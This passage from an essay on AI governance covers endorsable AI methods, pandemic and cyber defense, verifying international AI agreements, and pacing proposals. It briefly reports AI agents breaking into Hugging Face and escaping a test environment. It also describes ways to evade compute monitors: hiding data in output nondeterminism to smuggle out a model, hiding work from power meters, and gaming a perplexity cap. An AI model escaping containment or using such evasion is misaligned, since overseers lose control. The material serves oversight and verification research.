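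When people approve only a rule, and not each action taken under it, the rule can lead to actions they might have rejected. Power grids have had this problem for decades. Devices called relays disconnect a line within a fraction of a second when they detect a short circuit. In August 2003, a relay in Ohio treated a heavy overload as a short circuit and disconnected a major line, which helped spread a blackout that affected about 50 million people. The relay was following a rule that engineers had approved. A person who understood the situation might have left the line connected, but the relay acted too quickly for anyone to check.

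An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown under a fixed rule may also be able to avoid it by attacking more slowly, or set it off to disconnect machines that the hospital needs. The defender could instead order the system to disconnect whatever an AI considers malicious, which would respond better to unfamiliar attacks. But people would then have approved a rule without knowing what it permits, and the only reason to trust the AI's judgment might be its past success, which is grade 5 on the scale of endorsability.

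A reasonable compromise is to require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. The AI could cut off an office computer for ten minutes on its own judgment, since a mistake would do little harm, but would need a person's approval to shut down an intensive care unit's monitors. But if the system judges a million connections a day and wrongly blocks one in a thousand, staff will have a thousand complaints to deal with every day and may well switch it off. The compromise also leaves the most important machines exposed to an attacker who needs only seconds to do permanent damage, because the AI has to wait for approval before acting on them.

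### Defending against pandemics

In a pandemic, better ideas often save less time than faster production and use. In January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of a COVID-19 vaccine about two days after the virus's genome became public. American regulators authorized it on December 18. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved about two days out of about 340.

The rest of the time went mainly to manufacturing and trials. The first volunteer received a dose in mid-March. The main trial, with 30,000 people, began in late July and had to run until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the two groups. Even after authorization, supply reached poorer countries slowly, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

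Endorsable AI labor could shorten many of these steps by preparing trial plans, checking data for regulators, designing production lines and planning deliveries. Insight could save more time in some places. For example, a reliable way to predict side effects without a large trial would save months, but regulators would want to know why they should trust the predictions. A vaccine prepared in advance against a whole family of viruses would save even more time, and its inventor wouldn't have to explain it completely, because a trial can test a vaccine regardless of how it was invented. Such trials take time, so the work has to begin long before an outbreak.

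Other defenses, such as early detection, don't require anyone to know what the pathogen is. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for any sequence that is growing exponentially more common, including one that isn't in any database. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 30 days earlier is about a thousandth of the size, though finding it early helps only if someone acts on the warning.

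Protective equipment and cleaner air also work against unfamiliar diseases. A reusable respirator is a tight-fitting mask with replaceable filters, which remove airborne particles whatever germ they carry. Indoors, ventilation and filters reduce the number of infectious particles, and ultraviolet light can inactivate many of the rest. Conventional ultraviolet lamps have to shine above people's heads, but far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometers, that barely penetrates skin. They may therefore be safe to use in occupied rooms, though researchers are still studying long-term exposure and the ozone the lamps produce.

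Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If masks and cleaner air together cut transmission by 70%, each will infect 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak will shrink. This doesn't require superhuman ideas, but it does require factories that can make enough respirators, buildings with air-disinfecting lamps installed, and a public willing to wear the masks. All of this has to be in place early, so the decision to pay for it probably matters more than any limit on the AI that helps design it.

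An attacker with AI help might still create a disease worse than any natural one. Rescorla thinks developers can't entirely prevent such misuse, because anyone can run open models without safeguards. He expects the defenses to be largely physical, such as restricting dangerous materials and spotting suspicious orders for them. These methods are also familiar, and mostly require thorough routine work. But the attacker has an advantage, because one group may need to succeed only once, while the defenders have to equip billions of people.

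### Drexler on building defenses at scale

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could remove this disadvantage. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he argues that AI will expand "general implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, deploy and adapt complex systems quickly and at scale. This includes physical goods as well as software, because AI would also improve manufacturing and robotics. Societies could then build defenses in now unthinkable quantities, perhaps within years and in some scenarios within months.

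Drexler therefore considers it misleading to ask whether a technology favors defense. Asking this means assuming that both sides deploy roughly equal amounts. Suppose stopping an attack costs ten times as much as launching one. The attackers win if both sides spend the same, but defenders who can build a hundred times as much as the attackers can stop the attacks despite the higher cost.

This is the best argument that a defender does not need superhuman insight, because it makes defense a matter of quantity. It applies well to wastewater laboratories, respirators and software rewrites. It works much better against terrorists than against a rival state, which could expand its own capacity just as quickly. Drexler proposes to handle rivalry between states through coordinated deployment that each side can verify, so his proposal depends on agreements as well as production.

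The experience with software patches also counts against part of the argument. AI sped up the discovery of flaws long before anyone could test and install the fixes at the same rate. Drexler counts deployment as part of capacity, so he would say that AI had expanded only part of it so far. But testing and deployment depend on volunteers, hospital managers and regulators, and his scenario assumes that urgency will overcome bureaucratic routine. It sometimes does, as with the COVID-19 vaccines, but usually after the emergency has begun.

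### An attack outside every model

Producing more defenses doesn't help if they miss the actual weakness. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in how processors work. To save time, processors carry out some steps before establishing whether they are needed, and these shortcuts could reveal secret data. Nearly every modern computer had at least one of the flaws, and designers had used such shortcuts for more than twenty years. Even if reviewers had approved every line of a program and a proof that it was correct, the proof would have given no protection, because the usual mathematical model of a processor left out this effect.

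People discovered those flaws and could explain them, so an AI limited to endorsable methods might have found them too. Defense is harder if an AI attacker exploits something no human has understood, because a limited defender might fail to recognize the attack even while it is happening. In the earlier calculation, either side might find any of the flaws. But if the attacker can find a kind of flaw that the defender's methods never reveal, it can still use that kind after the defender has removed all the others.

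Defenders can prepare for damage without foreseeing its cause. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between making a harmful use of AI harder to attempt, stopping it from succeeding, and limiting the damage if it does. To limit the damage from attacks on essential services, they suggest measures such as spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. A hospital with paper records and a generator that isn't connected to any network will cope better with any kind of cyberattack. These preparations only help if defenders survive the first attack, so they offer little against an opponent that could disable every backup at once, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

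An AI without the limit might find such an attack before an enemy does. A defender could let the AI use any method to search for new ways to break into an isolated copy of a software system. People could confirm each break-in and then fix the weakness in ways they understand. But the defender would also have created a superhuman attacker, and would need to be sure that it couldn't escape and nobody could steal it.

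Biology has no safe equivalent, because confirming that a new pathogen could start a pandemic would require making it, and the test could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Defenders therefore can't use an unrestricted search to find what they have missed. They have to rely on barriers that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as respirators and lamps, but these would be of little use against a disease that doesn't spread through the air.

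## Whether agreements on AI can be verified this way

Drexler's plan for rivalry between states and any agreement to limit AI would both require each state to see what the other is deploying. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, Vance said he didn't know the answer, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes the remark to show that people dispute whether a country can safely hold back alone. Governments would accept limits more readily if they could confirm that their rivals were keeping to them.

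### What each side has to confirm

Advanced AI chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. Developers need thousands of them for months to train a leading model. Electricity has too many other uses to be a good sign of AI work, and an algorithm fits on a small drive. Rivals would therefore want to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are used for.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the problem into four claims. If a country declares one data center with 100,000 chips, all running an approved model for customers, its rival has to confirm that:

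1. the chips really did the declared work;
2. the work obeys the rules, for instance because the model passed the required tests;
3. the chips did no other large job;
4. the country has no other large collection of chips.

A country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 99% of the time but a hidden data center only 20% of the time, the country will hide a data center, so the whole system is only about 20% reliable.

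The second claim can depend on tests that don't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification says AI abilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors can therefore verify a limit on chips or computation more easily than a rule that models must be safe. But such a limit can fail to catch a dangerous model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could train a model above the limit, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that stays below the limit.

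### Counting chips and sending inspectors

Inspectors would account for chips by tracking them from the factory to their destruction. They could pick serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's records and visit those chips to check that they are where their owners say. This is fairly simple for new chips, but inspectors would also have to trace many of the estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips that Nvidia alone shipped in 2024.

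Satellite images and company accounts can help find undeclared chips. A country might put a data center underground or underwater to hide it from satellites, but it would then need more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear material this way, visiting sites and watching some of them around the clock with cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously monitor chip use at declared sites. An inspector can count racks of chips and check the seals on them, but can't see what the chips are computing.

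People who work at a site may know about violations there. Whistleblower programs, interviews and spying need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think governments could use them at short notice. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. If 500 people know about a violation and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. Automation makes an agreement more urgent, but it also reduces the number of people who could report a violation. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance of a report is about 10%.

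### Monitoring the network and the power supply

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data passing through, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The rival receives only the hashes, which don't reveal the data. Later the rival picks some of the hashes at random, and the data center's owner must supply the original data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data match the hashes and re-runs the computation that supposedly produced the data.

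The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret project out of the data center, but wouldn't stop the project from running. It could also let some data out, because re-running a language model doesn't always give exactly the same output. Checkers have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token (a word or part of a word) could carry about 0.1 hidden bits. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

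Exactly reproducible computation would close most of this gap, and some developers have already achieved it under fixed conditions. Nobody has built the full device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Specialists would still need to test the design by trying to defeat it, and it assumes guards can block every other way of communicating with the site.

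Power meters are simpler but reveal less. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation an operator could hide from someone who sees only a chip's power use. In the worst case, the readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the declared capacity. An operator who scheduled work to use the expected amount of energy could hide at least 41%. With the strictest additional rules, including re-running declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. In a data center with 100,000 chips, that is still the work of 5,900 chips, and Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips enough to matter.

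### Re-running a random sample

Re-running declared work is the best way to confirm the first of the four claims. During training, a developer regularly saves the state of the model, and the work between two saved states is called a segment. A checker can start from the first state, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the second state. A segment is false if the chips never ran it as declared, in which case they may have been free for other work.

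If 1% of the declared segments are false and inspectors re-run one at random, they have a 99% chance of picking an honest one. The chance of picking only honest ones 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The result hardly depends on the number of segments, as long as it is much larger than 300. If a country declares 100,000 segments, inspectors need to repeat only 0.3% of the work.

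The calculation assumes that the country must commit to its records before it learns which segments inspectors will pick, and that it can't influence the choice. It also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If a re-run does so only half the time, the chance of catching the cheat falls to about 78%. Baker and colleagues warn that a country might be able to construct fake records that pass a re-run, and that inspectors would need further tests to detect them.

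Detecting smaller violations requires much larger samples. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% of records are false, inspectors need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching one. With 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 for a similar chance. Checks can also produce false alarms. If small numerical differences make an honest segment fail its re-run once in a thousand times, an honest country has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. Inspectors would have to repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

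Even a perfect sample covers only work the country declared. It can't reveal a job the country left out of its records or an undeclared second data center, so inspectors also need the other methods.

### Hardware that reveals tampering

A feature called secure boot makes an AI chip start only with approved system software, which could log each job and sign the log with a secret key. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets one party test another's model without seeing it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

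Chips that monitor themselves would give inspectors the most precise information, but a state has the skill and the motive to break them. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A tamper-evident enclosure around the server is easier to make than a tamper-proof one. It only has to show damage that inspectors would notice when they examine a random sample, and doesn't have to keep an intruder out.

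| Means | What it helps confirm | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | All four claims, with unknown reliability | Usable now |
| Inspections and cameras | Chips at known sites | Routine for nuclear material |
| Chip accounting | No large hidden collection of chips | Feasible for new chips, hard for those already sold |
| Re-running samples | Declared work is real | Needs secure facilities and better tests for fakes |
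| Network monitoring | No results of secret work get out | Designed but not built |
| Power meters | No large undeclared job | Meters exist, but are weak evidence alone |
| Security features in chips | All four claims, if nobody can break them | Exist, but probably not secure against states |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also finds that the hardware methods best suited to a treaty mostly need more research or are speculative, and that those ready now would be of limited use for one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, is more optimistic, arguing that physical access to data centers can often replace missing technology if governments want an agreement enough. That is plausible, but data centers hold their owners' most valuable secrets, so the countries with the most to hide from competitors would have to accept the most intrusive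 inspections.

### Why rivals need a method they can both understand

Under an agreement, two hostile governments have to trust the same device, whereas in alignment research a developer can decide alone whether to trust a result. The inspecting government needs to know that the device will catch cheating, and the inspected government needs to know that it won't steal secrets or sabotage the chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides use identical devices of the simplest possible design, publish the designs, and take apart a random sample of them.

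A method for verifying agreements is of little use if people can't check the basis for its findings, even if it is very accurate. Suppose an American AI examines power readings from a Chinese data center and reports a 97% chance of a secret training run, but nobody can tell what in the readings led to that estimate. China would deny the charge and could reasonably suspect that the Americans had built the AI to make such charges. Other countries would have no evidence to examine before deciding whether to impose sanctions. American officials might hesitate to abandon a treaty based only on the AI's report.

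Rivals can dispute even a method that scientists understand well. In the 1980s, the United States said the Soviet Union had probably broken a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The evidence came from seismic waves, but these travel better through the rock at the main Soviet test site than at the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. Experts disagreed about how much to correct for this. In 1988, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force two years later with new rules for measurement.

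Verification methods have to be ones that humans can endorse, because their main purpose is to convince a rival. A brilliant test for cheating would fail at that purpose if no one could explain it. An AI limited to endorsable methods therefore gives up less in verification than it would in Go.

Methods that only suggest where to look are an exception. A government could let an inscrutable model pick a suspicious warehouse from satellite images, because inspectors can then go in and check for chips. A false lead does little harm if inspectors may visit as many sites as they like. But if a treaty allows only five surprise visits a year, each false lead uses up a fifth of them, and officials will want to know why the model chose that warehouse.

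### If an inscrutable search finds the device

An AI might search through millions of circuits, in a way nobody can follow, and find a simple device that computes hashes correctly and provably sends out nothing else. Each side could check the proof with its own software, study the circuit, and build its own copies and try to break them, all without knowing how the AI found the design. The requirement that both sides endorse the method therefore covers the device and the analysis of its data, but not how an AI searches for them.

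But a rival would have reason to care who ran the search. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might hold a secret key for predicting its output. The design was public, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the key existed. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. An AI that compares millions of designs has far more opportunities to pick one with a hidden weakness, and a proof that the device computes hashes correctly wouldn't necessarily rule out such a weakness.

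Both sides can reduce this danger by leaving the designer as few arbitrary choices as possible. Cankaya and colleagues do this for the random numbers their device needs. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result. The design also avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Optical splitters, which are passive pieces of glass, give each side a copy of the light signal, so each can check what the other's equipment sends.

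A proof about a circuit also doesn't show that a factory built that circuit, or that nobody can signal through the building's power lines. Engineers have to establish those things by scanning devices and inspecting sites. An unrestricted search might improve parts of the system, but most of the unfinished work on Baker and colleagues' list looks like ordinary engineering, such as comparing scans of a chip with its published design, modeling how much power a job should use, and attacking prototypes. AI that uses familiar methods could do much of this. Detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run may take new ideas, but these would have to come with an explanation anyway. Verification also requires each side to be willing to let a rival's inspectors in, which no AI can provide.

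### The US–China talks

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). There had been no official talks on the subject for two years. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that Washington might use the talks to contain China's technology. The first meeting took place in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

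After a summit later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't require either country to limit anything, so inspectors have nothing to verify yet.

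Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

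The military understanding would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. A weapon can run on a small computer, and an inspector may be unable to tell afterward whether an officer considered the decision or just pressed a button. A cap on large training runs would suit the available methods better. American and Chinese engineers could start building the monitoring devices together, and testing whether they can be defeated, before their governments agree on a cap.

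## How long the limit would have to hold

AI limited to endorsable methods can be slow and still do enough if it finishes before anyone builds a dangerous system without the limit. It might have enough time because less restricted developers are behind, or because governments hold them back. A verified cap on training runs would buy time, but whether it bought enough would depend on how long the remaining safety work takes.

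### Ten years of work in 13 months

Suppose the safety work would take human researchers ten years. AI does a share p of it, s times as fast as they would, and the rest goes at human pace. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run with more processors. If p is 0.9 and s is 100, the speed-up is about 9, and ten years of work takes about 13 months. If p is 0.99, the speed-up is about 50, and the work takes 2.4 months.

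| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66 months | 61 months | 60 months |
| 90% | 23 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 13 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Once AI is fast, the total time depends mostly on how much of the work people still do. If they do a tenth of it, an infinitely fast AI finishes only a month sooner than one that is 100 times as fast. Human review keeps the AI's share of the work down. A developer who uses MONA collects approval during training, so nobody has to check every later step, but people still have to decide which findings to rely on.

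The formula also shows which effects of the limit delay the job most. If endorsable methods make the AI half as fast, the job takes about 14 months instead of 13. If they require so much more review that p falls from 0.9 to 0.8, it takes 25 months. If they double the work by ruling out shortcuts, it takes 26. Dropping the limit saves the review time only if a program can check the results or people are willing to rely on unchecked results.

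Whether 13 months is fast enough for the safety work depends on the developer's lead. Karnofsky imagined a lead of six months to two years, but a lead shrinks if the limit slows the developer's progress. If a developer is six months ahead but now advances half as fast as its rival, the rival catches up after 12 months, a month before the safety work is finished. With a two-year lead, the developer could stop making its AI more capable and still finish the safety work 11 months before the rival catches up.

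### What the formula leaves out

Faster thinking doesn't make a vaccine trial or a long training run end sooner. *You can't skip exploration* describes research output as depending on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. Suppose people do only 1% of the safety work, but half of the rest is experiments that AI can speed up only threefold. Ten years of work then takes almost 22 months instead of 2.4.

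Some work also has to happen in sequence. If a project needs 20 two-week experiments, each designed using the results of the one before, it takes 40 weeks whether it has one AI researcher or a million. The number of copies a developer can run is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it can finish such a project.

The formula treats the time needed for human review as fixed, although AI could shorten that too. If reviewers worked twice as fast with AI help, the 13-month job would take about seven months. Such help counts as grade 3 on the scale of endorsability, so it is only as good as the AI's judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgment on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that human researchers agree with an experienced panel's preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI with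 poor taste in proposals can still help a reviewer by finding errors in a calculation, but it can't yet replace the reviewer's judgment of what is worth doing.

AI can also increase the amount of review people have to do. If it produces ten times as many papers, people have more to read, much as software maintainers had a backlog of reports after AI found thousands of flaws. In that case p falls as s rises, and the table is too optimistic.

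### How fast AI is improving at research

Choosing better experiments shortens the part of research that running extra copies of an AI can't shorten. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. It gave them eight new research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested, called the Researcher, proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison.

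Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and could run only one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

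The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

At this pace, if limiting an AI to endorsable methods halved its multiplier, its user would be about three months behind the frontier on this measure. Before December 2025, the same loss would have put the user 14 months behind. But rivals also make more progress in three months than they used to.

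The models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI's speed at reaching good results is therefore improving much faster than its ability to surpass them. This looks more like an advantage in scale than in insight, and the models' methods also suggest that. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality. Some tuned an existing recipe and others combined or modified known components. None of them used a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions.

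These results support the view that familiar methods can advance research considerably. However, like the results on finding software flaws, they come from models that developers trained largely on outcomes.

The problems also came with a quick, reliable score, which much safety research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from two models on four of the problems, the multipliers fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than experts at recognizing when a result was due to luck. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

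More thinking may partly make up for fewer experiments. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval includes zero.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend will continue and will apply to the much larger experiments at leading companies. Taken at face value, the new date leaves about two years. The job could be done in 13 months if AI were already doing 90% of the work at 100 times human speed. At three times human speed, it would take four years.

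### Whether developers would keep the limit

A developer that keeps the limit can lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each one gains by going ahead whatever the others do. Most developers already train their reasoning models on outcomes, so adopting the limit would mean giving up a method that works.

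The dilemma is less severe if breaking the limit mainly endangers whoever breaks it. A company that expected an outcome-trained AI to escape its control would have a selfish reason to keep the limit, even if its rivals dropped it. But companies disagree about how likely such disasters are, and the ones that worry least will be the first to drop the limit. A company that takes the risk would also get all the profits but bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

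Companies do sometimes accept setbacks for safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused again in September after another agent escaped from its test environment, and that the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". But stopping for a while after an accident is easier than accepting weaker AI for a year when nothing has gone wrong.

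Secrecy makes the limit still harder to keep. Someone who only uses a model can't tell whether its developer rewarded approved steps or good results. Inspectors could find out by re-running parts of the training, but they would need the code and the reward data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A developer that suspects others of cheating has little reason to keep to the limit itself. Companies' promises to use only endorsable methods are therefore unlikely to last 13 months without outside enforcement.

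### Proposals to slow everyone down

Some people at these companies want help with the problem. On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

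The letter asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). OpenAI supported this as a company, saying in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Employees of rival companies could sign such a letter fairly easily, because it asks for the ability to slow down without committing anyone to do so.

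In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If people could use AI for safety research during the wait, it would be worth about 1.5 to 2.3 years of human work at a speed-up of 9, and about 8 to 12 years at a speed-up of 50. The delay could therefore be far too short or nearly long enough, depending on how much of the work still has to be done at human pace.

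Amodei opposes a general pause. He wants Congress to regulate all leading developers, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response outside Anthropic as chilly.

OpenAI's proposal of November 30 would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

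The company suggests measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements a week earlier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that this shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

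### Kaplan's criticism of perplexity

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on December 4 and welcomed the idea of a shared measure. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning done after pretraining. It can therefore miss substantial differences in capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

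A cap on perplexity would therefore encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. This is a serious drawback for the limit to endorsable methods, because developers would have a new reason to reward whatever works when that is the main way left to improve their models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Across 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, improvement at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast as improvement at the frontier of such models, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. An AI that would otherwise have arrived in a year would then take about 23 months, or 16 at the upper end of the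 interval. Either would leave enough time for a 13-month job.

Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it treats every word with a Z as impossible, its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it hard to judge whether a company was cheating if it had started training its models to predict text in a different way.

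Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during the cap and could catch up very quickly by using them once it ends, or that a thief could use them sooner. They still favor the proposal, because a delay does harm only if the later acceleration outweighs the time gained. But they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, so they would prefer a cap that also restricts work on algorithms.

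Another approach is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, and let them use the rest for safety. This would suit AI limited to endorsable methods particularly well, because it would slow rivals without slowing the safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which activities should count toward the limit. But training a model to be more honest can look much like training it to be more useful. Westover and Sheffield would rather classify harmless work as capabilities work than miss something that speeds AI up, so a strict version of their rule could also slow some alignment experiments.

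### A cap on ability and a limit on methods

A limit to endorsable methods restricts how an AI may work, unlike a cap on ability, which restricts how capable it can become. A capped AI can still cheat on its tasks in ways nobody understands, as long as its overall ability stays under the cap. An AI limited to endorsable methods can be as fast as its developer's computers allow and can keep improving as people come to understand more.

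The two limits also guard against different dangers. The limit on methods is meant to stop training from teaching an AI harmful strategies, while OpenAI's cap is meant to help even if alignment succeeds. OpenAI warns in its essay that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

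A cap on overall ability and a limit to human-endorsable methods could each make the other easier to maintain. If a cap keeps AI close to human ability, people can judge more of the AI's proposals. The cap would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of using endorsable methods. A developer using them might reach the ceiling a few months after its rivals, but the rivals couldn't get further ahead while it caught up. Under a cap on perplexity alone, rivals could keep pulling ahead through outcome training.

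### As a bridge to superhuman AI

Developers could keep the limit only until safety research allowed them to build superhuman AI that people could trust. Competitors would have to give up the least under this option, and they may accept a year of restraint more readily than a permanent rule. A temporary limit would also only delay the benefits of superhuman insight, such as cures that people would never have found. If the safety research requires a fixed amount of work, a temporary slowdown can be long enough to finish it.

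But nobody knows how much work there is. If it would take people 50 years instead of ten, a ninefold speed-up would still leave a wait of more than five years. People would also have to recognize when the work was finished, which requires the kind of overall safety judgment they find hardest. Commercial pressure to declare success would increase as the wait went on. And if aligning a superintelligence takes ideas that no human can recognize as good, AI limited to human-endorsable methods would never finish the work.

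### As a step repeated with each generation

The limit could instead apply to each new generation of AI in turn, with each one helping people make the next one safe. No single step would have to be large, and people could correct mistakes along the way. OpenAI's plan to loosen its limits over time has a similar structure.

The safety work also has to be repeated for every generation. Suppose each generation needs safety work that would take humans two years, and rivals produce a new generation every four months. If AI does 90% of the work at 100 times human speed, the careful developer needs 2.6 months per generation and keeps up. If stronger systems are harder to review and AI's share falls to 80%, the developer needs five months and falls behind. It would fall further behind if rivals also sped up. Repeating this process therefore works only if review improves at least as fast as the systems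 under review, or if every developer has to wait for review to finish.

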